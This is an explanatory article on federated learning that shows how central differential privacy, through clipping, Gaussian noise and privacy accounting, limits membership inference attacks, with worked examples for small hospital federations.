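# Central differential privacy as a defence against membership inference in federated learning

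## What are membership inference and central differential privacy?

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server merges these changes into a shared model. Google has trained language models for its phone keyboard this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites hospitals that do the same with medical records and banks that do it to detect fraud.

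In federated learning, each party keeps its own records, but the trained model still depends on them. An attacker can exploit this through membership inference, which guesses whether a given record, or a given party's data, was used in training. Differential privacy is the main defence that comes with a proof. It uses random noise to mask each party's effect on the model, and a number called epsilon bounds how much can still leak. In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise.

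### One round of training

The usual algorithm is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced along with the term "federated learning". Call any party that holds data and sends model updates a participant, whether it is a phone, a hospital or a company. Training then goes in rounds:

1. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current model.
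2. Each of them trains that model on its own data, usually with many small steps of gradient descent, which shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the error on those records.
3. Each sends back its model update, which is the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and starts again.

If $\theta_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of records that participant holds, and $n$ is the total for the round, then

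$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

So a participant with more data counts for more. If three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, the largest supplies 60% of the weight in every step the model takes. (McMahan and colleagues wrote the algorithm as an average of whole models. The result is the same, because everyone starts the round from the same $\theta_t$.)

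In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) call training across phones and similar devices "cross-device" and training across organisations "cross-silo". A cross-device federation draws on millions or billions of devices but uses perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them in a round, so any one device rarely takes part. In a recent run for Google's English keyboard, Daly and colleagues combined data from 6,500 phones per round, and no phone contributed to more than three of the first 5,000 rounds. A cross-silo federation typically has between 2 and 100 members, each of which can take part in every round.

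One phone among 5,000 equal participants supplies 0.02% of the average, while one hospital among four supplies 25% in every round. The noise needed to hide the phone can therefore be tiny relative to the average, but hiding the hospital takes much more.

### Membership inference as a guessing game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game. Someone trains a model on a dataset, then flips a fair coin to choose a record, from the training data on heads or fresh from the same population on tails. The attacker gets the record and access to the model, and has to say which way the coin fell. Blind guessing is right half the time, so any accuracy reliably above 50% has to come from information in the model. The game also works for whole participants, in which case the coin decides whether a particular hospital's data went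 into training.

An attacker who already holds a person's record can still learn something new by finding out that it was in a model's training data. Suppose an insurer has a customer's routine blood results, and a hospital has trained a model only on patients with HIV. If the insurer can tell that those blood results were in the training data, it learns that the customer has HIV. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) made this argument about clinical records when it brought the attack to machine learning.

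Geneticists had run into the problem earlier. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample even when that person supplied less than 0.1% of it. The same idea applies to the average gene frequencies that disease studies publish. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access even to those averages for studies they had funded (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*).

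Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that the threat to machine-learning models is serious. They argue that a real attacker rarely gets an unequivocal answer, partly because members are usually a small minority of the people an attacker might ask about. They accept that membership can itself be a disclosure when the dataset has a sensitive context, such as an addiction programme. The HIV cohort is a case of that kind. Still, their point that members are rare is a good one, and it affects how to read an attack's score.

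### Why members stand out

Training lowers the model's error on the training records and, ideally, lowers it just as much on new records. If the error on new records falls less, the model has overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of particular records along with the general pattern. Members then tend to have lower error than non-members, so an attacker can guess "member" whenever the error is low.

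If a model classifies 95% of its training records correctly but only 80% of new ones, an attacker can guess "member" whenever the model gets a record right. This identifies 95% of members but also mislabels 80% of non-members. If a record is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, the attacker is right $(95\% + 20\%)/2 = 57.5\%$ of the time. Yeom and colleagues prove that, for this kind of attack, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates (here 15 percentage points) equals the gap between the model's error on new data and its error on training data.

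Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed. The same paper constructs a training procedure that generalises well but still lets an attacker who knows a secret key determine membership exactly. The case is contrived, but it shows that good test accuracy does not prove privacy. In practice, the usual concern is small datasets. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models built on small hospital cohorts often memorise much of their training data.

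### Scoring an attack

Three measures come up constantly. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Accuracy is the share of all its guesses that are right, normally on a test set with equal numbers of both. Take two attacks on 100 members and 100 non-members:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
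|---|---|---|
| "Member" guesses among the 100 members | 60 | 20 |
| "Member" guesses among the 100 non-members | 40 | 0 |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

The accuracies are identical, since each attack makes 120 correct guesses out of 200. But an accusation from attack A is weak evidence, while attack B has exposed 20 people with no false alarms. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue on these grounds that accuracy is the wrong headline number, and that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. (A test with 100 non-members is far too small for that. A single false alarm already makes 1%.)

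The contrast is sharper when members are rare. Jebreel and colleagues assume that only 10% of the people an attacker asks about are members. Among 1,000 such people, attack A would flag 60 of the 100 members and 360 of the 900 non-members, so only one in seven of the people it flags would be a member. Accuracy of 60% on a balanced test can therefore matter very little or quite a lot in practice, depending on which errors the attack makes.

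### Who the attacker is

How much an attacker can do depends on what it gets to see, and in federated learning that varies a great deal:

- The server receives each participant's update separately, round after round. An update can be very revealing. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that works from word counts, where the non-zero entries in a phone's update show exactly which words its owner typed.
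- A participant receives the combined model at the start of each round it joins, so it can collect a series of snapshots. It also knows its own update and can subtract it. In a federation of two that knows its averaging weights, the remainder is the other side's update. In a federation of four it is a blend of three.
- An outsider has only the finished model. Often it can't even inspect the parameters, and has to send in records and look at the predictions that come back. Shokri and colleagues designed their attack for this situation.

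Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, find that the likely attackers in federated learning are mostly insiders, who can watch the model change during training. Some can also interfere, such as by sending updates that increase the leak. The server may not be neutral either, since in a cross-silo federation one of the participants may do the averaging and so hold everyone else's updates.

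### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the whole training procedure. Imagine running the procedure twice, once on a dataset $D$ and once on a neighbouring dataset $D'$, which is the same except that one participant's data is missing. Because the procedure involves random noise, each run could produce many different models. The definition requires the two ranges of possible results to be nearly alike. In the form that McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, apply to federated averaging, a procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

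$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta .$$

The set $O$ can be any event, including "the released model makes the attacker guess *member*", which is how the definition applies to membership inference. The inequality must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so adding a participant can't make an event much more or much less likely.

Epsilon, the privacy budget, sets the allowed factor. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor is 1, and the participant's data has no effect on the result (leaving delta aside). At 0.1 it is about 1.11, at 1 about 2.7, and at 10 about 22,000. If an output has a 10% chance of occurring without a hospital's data, its chance with that data is at most about 27% at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the definition sets no useful upper limit on that chance.

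Delta is a small allowance for the epsilon bound to fail. It must be small because a procedure that published everyone's data with probability $\delta$, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, give a delta of $10^{-10}$ for Google's keyboard models. McMahan and colleagues, in their 2017 privacy table, set $\delta = 1/K^{1.1}$, where $K$ is the number of participants. This is sensible for a million phones, but for four hospitals it gives about 0.22, which would permit a complete leak in more than one run in five. A small federation therefore has to set delta some other way.

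The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows, so it still applies to a participant who subtracts its own update. Further computation on the output can't weaken it either. If $M$'s output is the full series of combined models, the guarantee covers both a participant who saw all of them and an outsider who queries only the last.

### What the guarantee hides

The definition doesn't specify what makes two datasets neighbours. They differ by all of one participant's data under participant-level protection, and by a single record under record-level protection. McMahan and colleagues chose the participant level for their keyboard model because one person types thousands of words and may type the same secret several times, so hiding each word separately isn't enough. The same problem may arise with a patient who has ten hospital visits.

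A record-level guarantee can be converted to a participant-level one, but it becomes much weaker. For a hospital with 1,000 records, a record-level epsilon of 1 becomes a participant-level epsilon of 1,000, which is no protection at all. Participant-level protection also covers single records, though epsilon may double because changing one record amounts to removing the hospital and adding back a slightly different one. Participant-level protection is therefore stronger, but it is also harder to achieve when the participant is a quarter of the federation.

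### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, participants send their true updates to the server. The server scales down any that are too large, adds noise to their sum or average, and adds the round's privacy loss to a running total before sending out the new model. With local noise, each participant adds noise to its own update before sending it, so the server never receives an update without noise. The average then includes every participant's noise, which makes it harder to train a useful model.

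Where the noise is added and what it hides are separate choices, though people often conflate them. Flower's *Differential Privacy*, a guide to a software framework for federated learning, gives "user-level" as another name for central differential privacy. Central differential privacy is usually user-level in practice, but an epsilon means little unless the reader knows both who added the noise and what counts as a neighbouring dataset.

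According to the guide, central noise requires trust in the server. The server receives the updates before it adds the noise, so the guarantee doesn't limit what it can learn from them. This is true even of an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives. Central differential privacy therefore defends against other participants and outsiders, and only if the server adds the noise.

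Participants can reduce how much they have to trust the server. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. If each participant also adds a small share of the noise, the server sees only a noisy sum. Google's newest system instead trains the model and adds the noise inside sealed-off hardware that proves to each phone which program it will run. The phones upload encrypted data rather than updates, and outsiders can inspect the program. This moves the trust from Google's operators to the chips, which have known security limitations, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. A group of hospitals that lets one member run an ordinary server has neither safeguard, and its epsilon does not measure what that member can find out.

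## How does the server limit what one participant can reveal?

The server shrinks any model update longer than a set length to that length, then adds enough random noise to the sum of the updates to mask any one of them. Two groups published this method for federated averaging at about the same time in 2017: McMahan and colleagues at Google, in their keyboard paper, and Geyer, Klein and Nabi at SAP and ETH Zurich, in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*. Both adapted DP-SGD, an algorithm that Abadi and colleagues had published in 2016 for training on one pooled dataset, to give participant-level rather than record-level protection.

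### The algorithm

Before training starts, the server fixes the clipping bound $S$, the noise multiplier $z$, a delta, and the largest epsilon it will accept. Each round then goes like this:

1. The server selects participants, including each of the $K$ available with probability $q$. (If $q = 1$, everyone takes part.)
2. Each selected participant $k$ computes its update $\Delta_k$, as in ordinary federated averaging.
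3. If the update is longer than $S$, the participant or the server scales it down to length $S$. Shorter updates stay as they are.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every parameter of the sum.
6. It divides by $qK$, the number of participants it expected to select, and adds the result to the model.
7. The privacy accountant adds the round's privacy loss to the running total. If another round would exceed the budget, training stops.

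Writing $C_t$ for the participants selected in round $t$, the new model is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{qK}\left(\sum_{k \in C_t} \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2S^2 I)\right).$$

The server divides by the expected number of participants because the actual number changes when somebody leaves, and the noise would have to hide that change too. McMahan and colleagues prove that a fixed denominator limits one participant's effect on the average to $S/(qK)$. For a denominator that follows the actual number, subject to a floor, their bound is twice as large, so the server would have to add twice the noise. They found that the two versions trained equally well, so they kept the fixed denominator.

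Larger participants can also count for more, up to a cap. With a cap of 3,000 records, the three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records have weights of 1/3, 1 and 1, and the denominator is the sum of the weights times $q$. The largest hospital then supplies 43% of the total weight, compared with 60% without the cap.

Geyer and colleagues fixed epsilon at 8 and used the accountant to track delta, rather than the reverse. Delta grew with each round, and they stopped training once it reached a threshold. With 100 participants and a threshold of $10^{-3}$, their best run lasted only 11 rounds. With 10,000 participants, it lasted 412 rounds, even with a stricter threshold of $10^{-6}$.

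### Why clipping comes before noise

Suppose four hospitals send updates of length 1, 1, 1 and 50, and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to their sum. The noise hides each of the first three fairly well, but the fourth shifts the sum by 25 standard deviations, so its participation is obvious. Adding more noise doesn't fix this, because another dataset might produce an update of length 500. Neural network updates have no natural maximum length, so no finite amount of noise can guarantee privacy without clipping.

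Clipping sets to $S$ the sensitivity, which is the most that one participant can change the sum. It keeps the direction of the update. For example, with $S = 1$, the update $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$.

Because the noise is proportional to $S$, the privacy guarantee depends on $z$ and not on $S$. Halving $S$ halves the noise and leaves epsilon unchanged. $S$ still affects accuracy, because a low bound discards part of the longer updates and a high one adds more noise. In McMahan and colleagues' language model, values of $S$ between 10 and 20 made little difference to training speed.

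Epsilon doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. A hospital's update moves the sum in one direction, and only the noise along that direction helps to hide it. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so a model with a million parameters needs the same $z$ as a model with ten. The larger model loses more accuracy, however, because noise is added to every parameter. With $S = 1$, $z = 0.8$ and a million parameters, the noise vector is about 800 long, while the sum of four clipped updates is at most 4 long. Training can still make progress, since the noise points in a random direction each round and partly averages out, but this much noise makes it difficult for a small federation.

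### What one round costs

Along the direction of one hospital's update, the released sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation $zS$, whether or not the hospital takes part. Taking part shifts the curve by at most $S$, or $1/z$ standard deviations. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call this distance $\mu$ and use it as a measure of privacy in its own right. The smaller $\mu$ is, the more the two curves overlap and the harder it is for an attacker to tell them apart.

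To get an epsilon from $\mu$, they use an exact formula:

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu) \;-\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. One picks a delta and solves for epsilon numerically.

The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how many times likelier that output is with the hospital's data than without it. For Gaussian noise, the loss follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu^2/2$ and standard deviation $\mu$ when the hospital takes part. The first term of the formula is the probability that this loss exceeds epsilon. The second term is $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of the same outputs without the hospital. The definition already permits that much of the first term, and delta has to cover the rest.

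With $z = 0.8$, one round has $\mu = 1/0.8 = 1.25$. At $\varepsilon = 5.68$, the first term is about $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and the second is about $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$, so their difference, delta, is about $10^{-5}$. A single round therefore has an epsilon of about 5.7 at that delta.

Many guides give a simpler rule, $z = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\,/\,\varepsilon$. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, note that its proof covers only epsilons below 1 and show that the rule can't hold for large ones. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the rule gives $z = 4.8$ when 3.7 is enough. At $\varepsilon = 10$ it gives too little noise, with $z = 0.48$ when the exact condition requires 0.50, and the true delta is about $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$, more than double the promised value. Federated learning often uses epsilons well above 1, so the exact formula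 is the safer choice.

### What a hundred rounds cost

Every round releases another noisy sum, and an attacker who has the whole series can combine them. Averaging 100 measurements of the same thing cuts the random error tenfold, so after 100 rounds a participant's effect may stand out ten times more clearly. In Dong and colleagues' terms, the squares of the separate $\mu$ values add up. If everyone takes part in each of $T$ rounds, the total is

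$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{1}{z^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{z^2}} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{z}.$$

Removing a hospital from round 1 changes the model that the other hospitals train in round 2, and so changes their updates too. This adds no further privacy loss, because the other hospitals receive only the noisy model, and the accountant has already counted what that model reveals. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) presents the supporting theorem that, with Gaussian noise, the total privacy loss is the same as if the sequence of models had been fixed in advance.

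For $z = 0.8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the costs are:

| Rounds, all participants in each | $\mu$ | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 3.95 | 24 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 131 |

Adding the epsilons of 100 rounds would give 568, and the deltas would add up to $10^{-3}$. This bound is valid but very loose, so the server needs a proper accountant. Even the accountant's epsilon of 131 is useless as a guarantee. A looser delta wouldn't change that, because the mean privacy loss at $\mu = 12.5$ is already 78.

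It makes more sense to start from the epsilon and work back to the noise. For 100 rounds with full participation, again at $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

| Target epsilon | Largest allowed $\mu$ | Required $z$ | Noise per parameter in the average of four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 | $1.2S$ |
| 5.8 | 1.27 | 7.9 | $2.0S$ |
| 1 | 0.27 | 37 | $9.3S$ |

The last column is $zS/4$. With 1,000 participants instead of four, the noise in the average would be 250 times smaller at the same epsilon, which is the main reason accuracy depends so heavily on the size of the federation.

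Each round uses up some of the privacy budget, epsilon. If the server keeps the noise multiplier $z$ at 0.8, two rounds use up a budget of 10. To run four times as many rounds at the same epsilon, the server has to double $z$. It therefore helps if participants do more local training per round, so that fewer rounds are needed.

These figures describe the worst case, in which a participant's update has the full length $S$ and points in the same direction every time. Real updates may reveal less. However, the accountant covers only the releases that someone enters into it. Geyer and colleagues, for example, set $S$ in each round to the median length of the updates, which is itself information about private data. They concede that this is technically a privacy violation but think the leak is small. Trial runs on the real data to choose a learning rate or clipping bound can also leak information,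 so they belong in the total.

### Removing a participant or replacing one

All of these epsilons are based on comparing a run that includes a participant's data with a run that leaves it out. Some papers instead compare two runs in which the participant has different data. Removing a clipped update changes the sum by at most $S$, but replacing it can change the sum by up to $2S$, if the old and new updates both have length $S$ and point in opposite directions.

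Pillutla and colleagues show that the same noise gives twice the $\mu$ when neighbouring datasets are defined by replacement instead of removal. If delta stays at $10^{-5}$, epsilon more than doubles, from 1 to about 2.2 or from 10 to about 24. Published values are therefore comparable only under the same convention. McMahan and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by addition or removal, while *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) defines them by replacement.

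In a federation of four hospitals, everyone may know that there are four members, so "removal" needs some interpretation. Pillutla and colleagues describe a version that fits this case, called zero-out, which compares the real run with one in which a hospital sends an update of all zeros. The number of participants stays the same and can be public, the sensitivity is still $S$, and the guarantee covers whether the hospital's data had any influence.

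### How random selection lowers epsilon

Someone who wasn't selected in a round has nothing to hide in it. If an attacker can't tell who was selected, this uncertainty protects everybody. Suppose that taking part would make some output at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times likelier, and that the server selects each participant with probability $q$. Then the factor for the round as a whole drops to

$$1 - q + q\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

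If we ignore $\delta$, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor falls from 2.72 to about 1.02 when $q = 1\%$ and remains 2.72 when $q = 1$.

Over many rounds, epsilon depends heavily on the fraction of participants selected per round. In the privacy table of McMahan and colleagues, when the server selects about 1,000 of a million participants per round with $z = 1$, epsilon is 1.28 after 1,000 rounds and 8.13 after a million. If the server selects 10,000 per round, epsilon is 187 after a million rounds. Calculating the privacy loss therefore requires $q$ as well as $z$ and the number of rounds.

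TensorFlow's *Differential Privacy in TFF*, a tutorial for Google's federated-learning software, has a smaller example. The dataset contains handwriting from 3,383 people, and the server selects about 120 of them per round. With $z = 1.2$ and 100 rounds, the accountant gives an epsilon of 2 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If all 3,383 people took part in every round with the same $z$, the formula above would give about 69.

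That comparison overstates the benefit of random selection. With everyone taking part, the server divides the noise by 3,383 instead of 120, so it can add much more without making the average noisier. If it keeps the noise in the average at the tutorial's level of $0.01S$ per parameter, $z$ rises to about 34 and epsilon is about 1.1. (Part of the gap between 1.1 and 2 may be due to a looser accountant for the random selection.) Selecting a few participants per round therefore mainly saves work, since 120 devices do nearly as well as 3,383 would. This is very useful for phones.

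Random selection can't help four hospitals much. If all four take part in every round, $q$ is 1 and selection adds no privacy. They could instead include each hospital with probability one half, and Dong and colleagues explain that selecting half of a dataset makes a procedure roughly twice as private. But the average would then contain about two updates instead of four, so the same noise would distort it about twice as much. The hospitals would also have to keep the selection secret from one another, which is difficult because a hospital's staff can see whether their own servers were busy and may hear about the others.

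### Adaptive clipping

Later systems changed how the server picks $S$. A good value is hard to guess because typical update lengths ranged from 0.22 to 135 across the six tasks that Andrew and colleagues tested, and the lengths also changed during training. Their method automatically adjusts $S$ to follow a value such as the median update length and, unlike the median rule of Geyer and colleagues, does so privately.

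Each participant sends one extra bit, which is 1 if its update was no longer than the current $S$ and 0 otherwise. The server adds noise to the count of ones and divides by the number of participants to get a noisy fraction $\tilde b$. It then updates the bound:

$$S \leftarrow S \cdot e^{-0.2\,(\tilde b - 0.5)}.$$

$S$ shrinks a little if more than half of the updates were short enough, and grows if fewer were. When every update is too long, $S$ increases tenfold in about 23 rounds, so the server can safely start with a value far too low.

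With 100 participants per round and an overall $z$ of 1, the server needs only 0.5% more noise on the updates to keep epsilon unchanged when it collects the extra bit. Clipping to the median beat the best fixed bound found in hindsight on three of the six tasks, did about as well on two, and did worse on one. TensorFlow now builds adaptive clipping into its recommended method, and Flower offers it alongside a fixed bound.

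This method works badly for four participants, though. The recommended noise on the count is one twentieth of the number of participants, or 0.2 here. With so little noise, the bits alone would exceed the privacy budget unless $z$ were below 0.4. At $z = 5$, the noise on the count must have a standard deviation above 2.5, although the count only runs from 0 to 4. Keeping the extra noise on the updates to 0.5% would take a standard deviation of about 25, and $S$ would then change at random. A small federation is probably better off choosing a fixed $S$ in advance, using public or synthetic data.

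### Noise that cancels later

Another change concerns the noise itself. In the original algorithm each round's noise is independent, so the errors pile up in the model. Correlated noise takes back part of an earlier round's noise in a later one. In the simplest version, if $\xi_t$ is fresh noise for round $t$, the server adds

$$\xi_t - \lambda\,\xi_{t-1}$$

with some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each single step becomes noisier, but the model depends on the running total of the steps, and there most of the old noise cancels. The cancellation has a price. Since the rounds now share noise, an attacker can combine them to learn more, and the server has to make $\xi_t$ larger to compensate.

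On balance this can help considerably. Pillutla and colleagues simulated 40 steps with both kinds of noise at the same privacy level. Correlated noise raised the typical error of a single step from 1.10 to 1.70 but cut the error of the running total from 6.02 to 2.34. For the simple version above with a well-chosen $\lambda$, they show that the worst squared error grows with the square root of the number of rounds rather than linearly, and more elaborate patterns do better still.

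Google reported in 2024 that it uses this kind of noise to train language models for phones, according to *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025). Elaborate noise patterns require the noise of many past rounds, which takes memory or computing time. *DP-λCGD* (2026) introduces a method that uses about as much memory as independent noise but improves accuracy.

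But the square-root result assumes that each participant joins only one round. Phones come close to this because each one rarely takes part, but hospitals may join every round. If a hospital's update has length $S$ and the same direction in all $T$ rounds, it shifts the total by $TS$. Independent noise in that total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}\,zS$. Dividing the shift by this standard deviation gives $\sqrt{T}/z$, which is exactly the $\mu$ of the whole run. Less noise in the final total would give a larger $\mu$, so for four hospitals that always take part, correlated noise can't reduce that noise without weakening the guarantee.

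## What does a given epsilon guarantee against a membership guess?

Epsilon limits how accurate any membership inference attack can be. An attacker who would otherwise be guessing at random can be right at most 73% of the time when epsilon is 1. At 5.8 the limit is 99.7%, which guarantees almost no protection. These limits hold for any kind of noise, but with the Gaussian noise that servers usually add, the best possible attack is right about 55% of the time at an epsilon of 1 and 74% at 5.8.

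### From the definition to a limit on attacks

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain hospital's data went into training, and let $O$ be the set of outputs that lead it to answer "member". The probability of $O$ is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the hospital took part and its false-positive rate (FPR) if not. The definition of differential privacy then gives

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

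The definition also applies to the outputs that lead to "non-member", with the two datasets swapped:

$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta .$$

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) defines differential privacy as a constraint on every possible test. The guarantee therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and attackers with unlimited computing power.

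With $\varepsilon = 1$ and ignoring delta, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of members, and one with a 10% rate can identify at most 27%. At a 50% rate, the first inequality allows 136%, which is no constraint, but the mirror inequality still limits the attack to 82%.

At even odds, accuracy is the average of TPR and $1 - \text{FPR}$. Adding the two inequalities and solving for that average gives

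$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}},$$

or $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ when delta is zero. A delta of $10^{-5}$ makes no visible difference.

Some procedures leak this much. In randomised response, for example, a hospital publishes whether it took part but lies with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0$, and an attacker who takes the published answer as true will be right with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. So nobody can prove a tighter limit from epsilon alone.

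### When members are rare

An attacker rarely starts from even odds. If it believes beforehand that the hospital took part with probability $p$, then seeing the output can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ (again with $\delta = 0$), and its new belief is at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The table gives the limits for any procedure with a given epsilon:

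| Epsilon | Best accuracy at even odds | Most members identified at 1% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 45% |
| 5.8 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.996% | 99.96% |

If only 10% of candidates are members, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 90% of the time. No attack can be more accurate than that until epsilon exceeds $\ln 9$, about 2.2. In general, if a fraction $p$ of candidates are members, the highest possible accuracy is the largest of $p$, $1-p$ and $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. An attacker can still learn a good deal when epsilon is too low to improve accuracy. With 10% members and an epsilon of 2, the probability it assigns to a particular hospital being a member could rise from 10% to 45%.

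Delta complicates the limit on belief. It is tempting to read $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ as "the epsilon limit holds except with probability $\delta$", but this is wrong in general, as Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*. They prove a slightly weaker statement. For any failure rate $\delta'$ larger than $\delta$, the limit holds with probability at least $1 - \delta'$ if one replaces epsilon with

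$$\varepsilon' = \ln\frac{\delta' e^{\varepsilon} + \delta}{\delta' - \delta} .$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\delta' = 1\%$, this comes to 1.001. So in at least 99% of training runs the figures in the table are right for practical purposes.

Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, give an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of $1/(10n)$ for $n$ records as an example of settings that rule out any accurate attack. They also prove a near-converse for one simple task, estimating the average of Gaussian data with more dimensions than records. For that task, any procedure much more accurate than the private one lets an attacker identify at least one member with high probability and almost no false alarms, so a better choice of noise can't avoid the loss of accuracy.

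### Why Gaussian noise leaks less than epsilon suggests

Randomised response and Gaussian noise can have the same epsilon but differ greatly in how accurately they let an attacker guess membership. With Gaussian noise, the protection depends on the run's total $\mu$, which is $\sqrt{T}/z$ for a hospital that joins every round. In the worst case, the attacker sees one draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 if the hospital stayed out and on $\mu$ if it took part.

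The best attack is to choose a threshold $t$ and answer "member" when the draw is above it. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi(\mu - t).$$

Raising $t$ lowers both rates. Plotting the share of members missed against the false-positive rate gives the Gaussian trade-off curve of Dong and colleagues. At a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, every attack must miss at least this share of members:

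$$f_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big).$$

At even odds the best threshold is halfway between the two centres, at $\mu/2$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(\mu/2)$. For 1% false positives the threshold has to be 2.326, so the attack identifies $\Phi(\mu - 2.326)$ of the members. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ throughout:

| Epsilon | $\mu$ | Best accuracy at even odds | Members identified at 1% false positives | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
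|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 51% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 55% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| 5.8 | 1.27 | 74% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 84% | 37% | 14% |

At an epsilon of 5.8, the best accuracy of a membership guess falls from 99.7% to 74%, and the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate falls from 99.7% to 15%.

The gap arises because the same Gaussian noise satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, and people usually publish only one. The noise that gives $(5.8, 10^{-5})$ also gives $(2, 0.074)$ and $(0, 0.475)$. Putting $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.475$ into the accuracy formula gives 73.8%, which is exactly the Gaussian limit. The pair $(2, 0.074)$ limits the true-positive rate at 1% false positives to 14.8%, close to the exact limit of 14.6%. With a delta as small as $10^{-5}$, the published epsilon mostly describes very rare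 outcomes. If the hospital took part, the median run at $\varepsilon = 5.8$ moves an attacker from even odds to a 69% belief that it did, and that belief exceeds 99.7% in about one run in 23,000.

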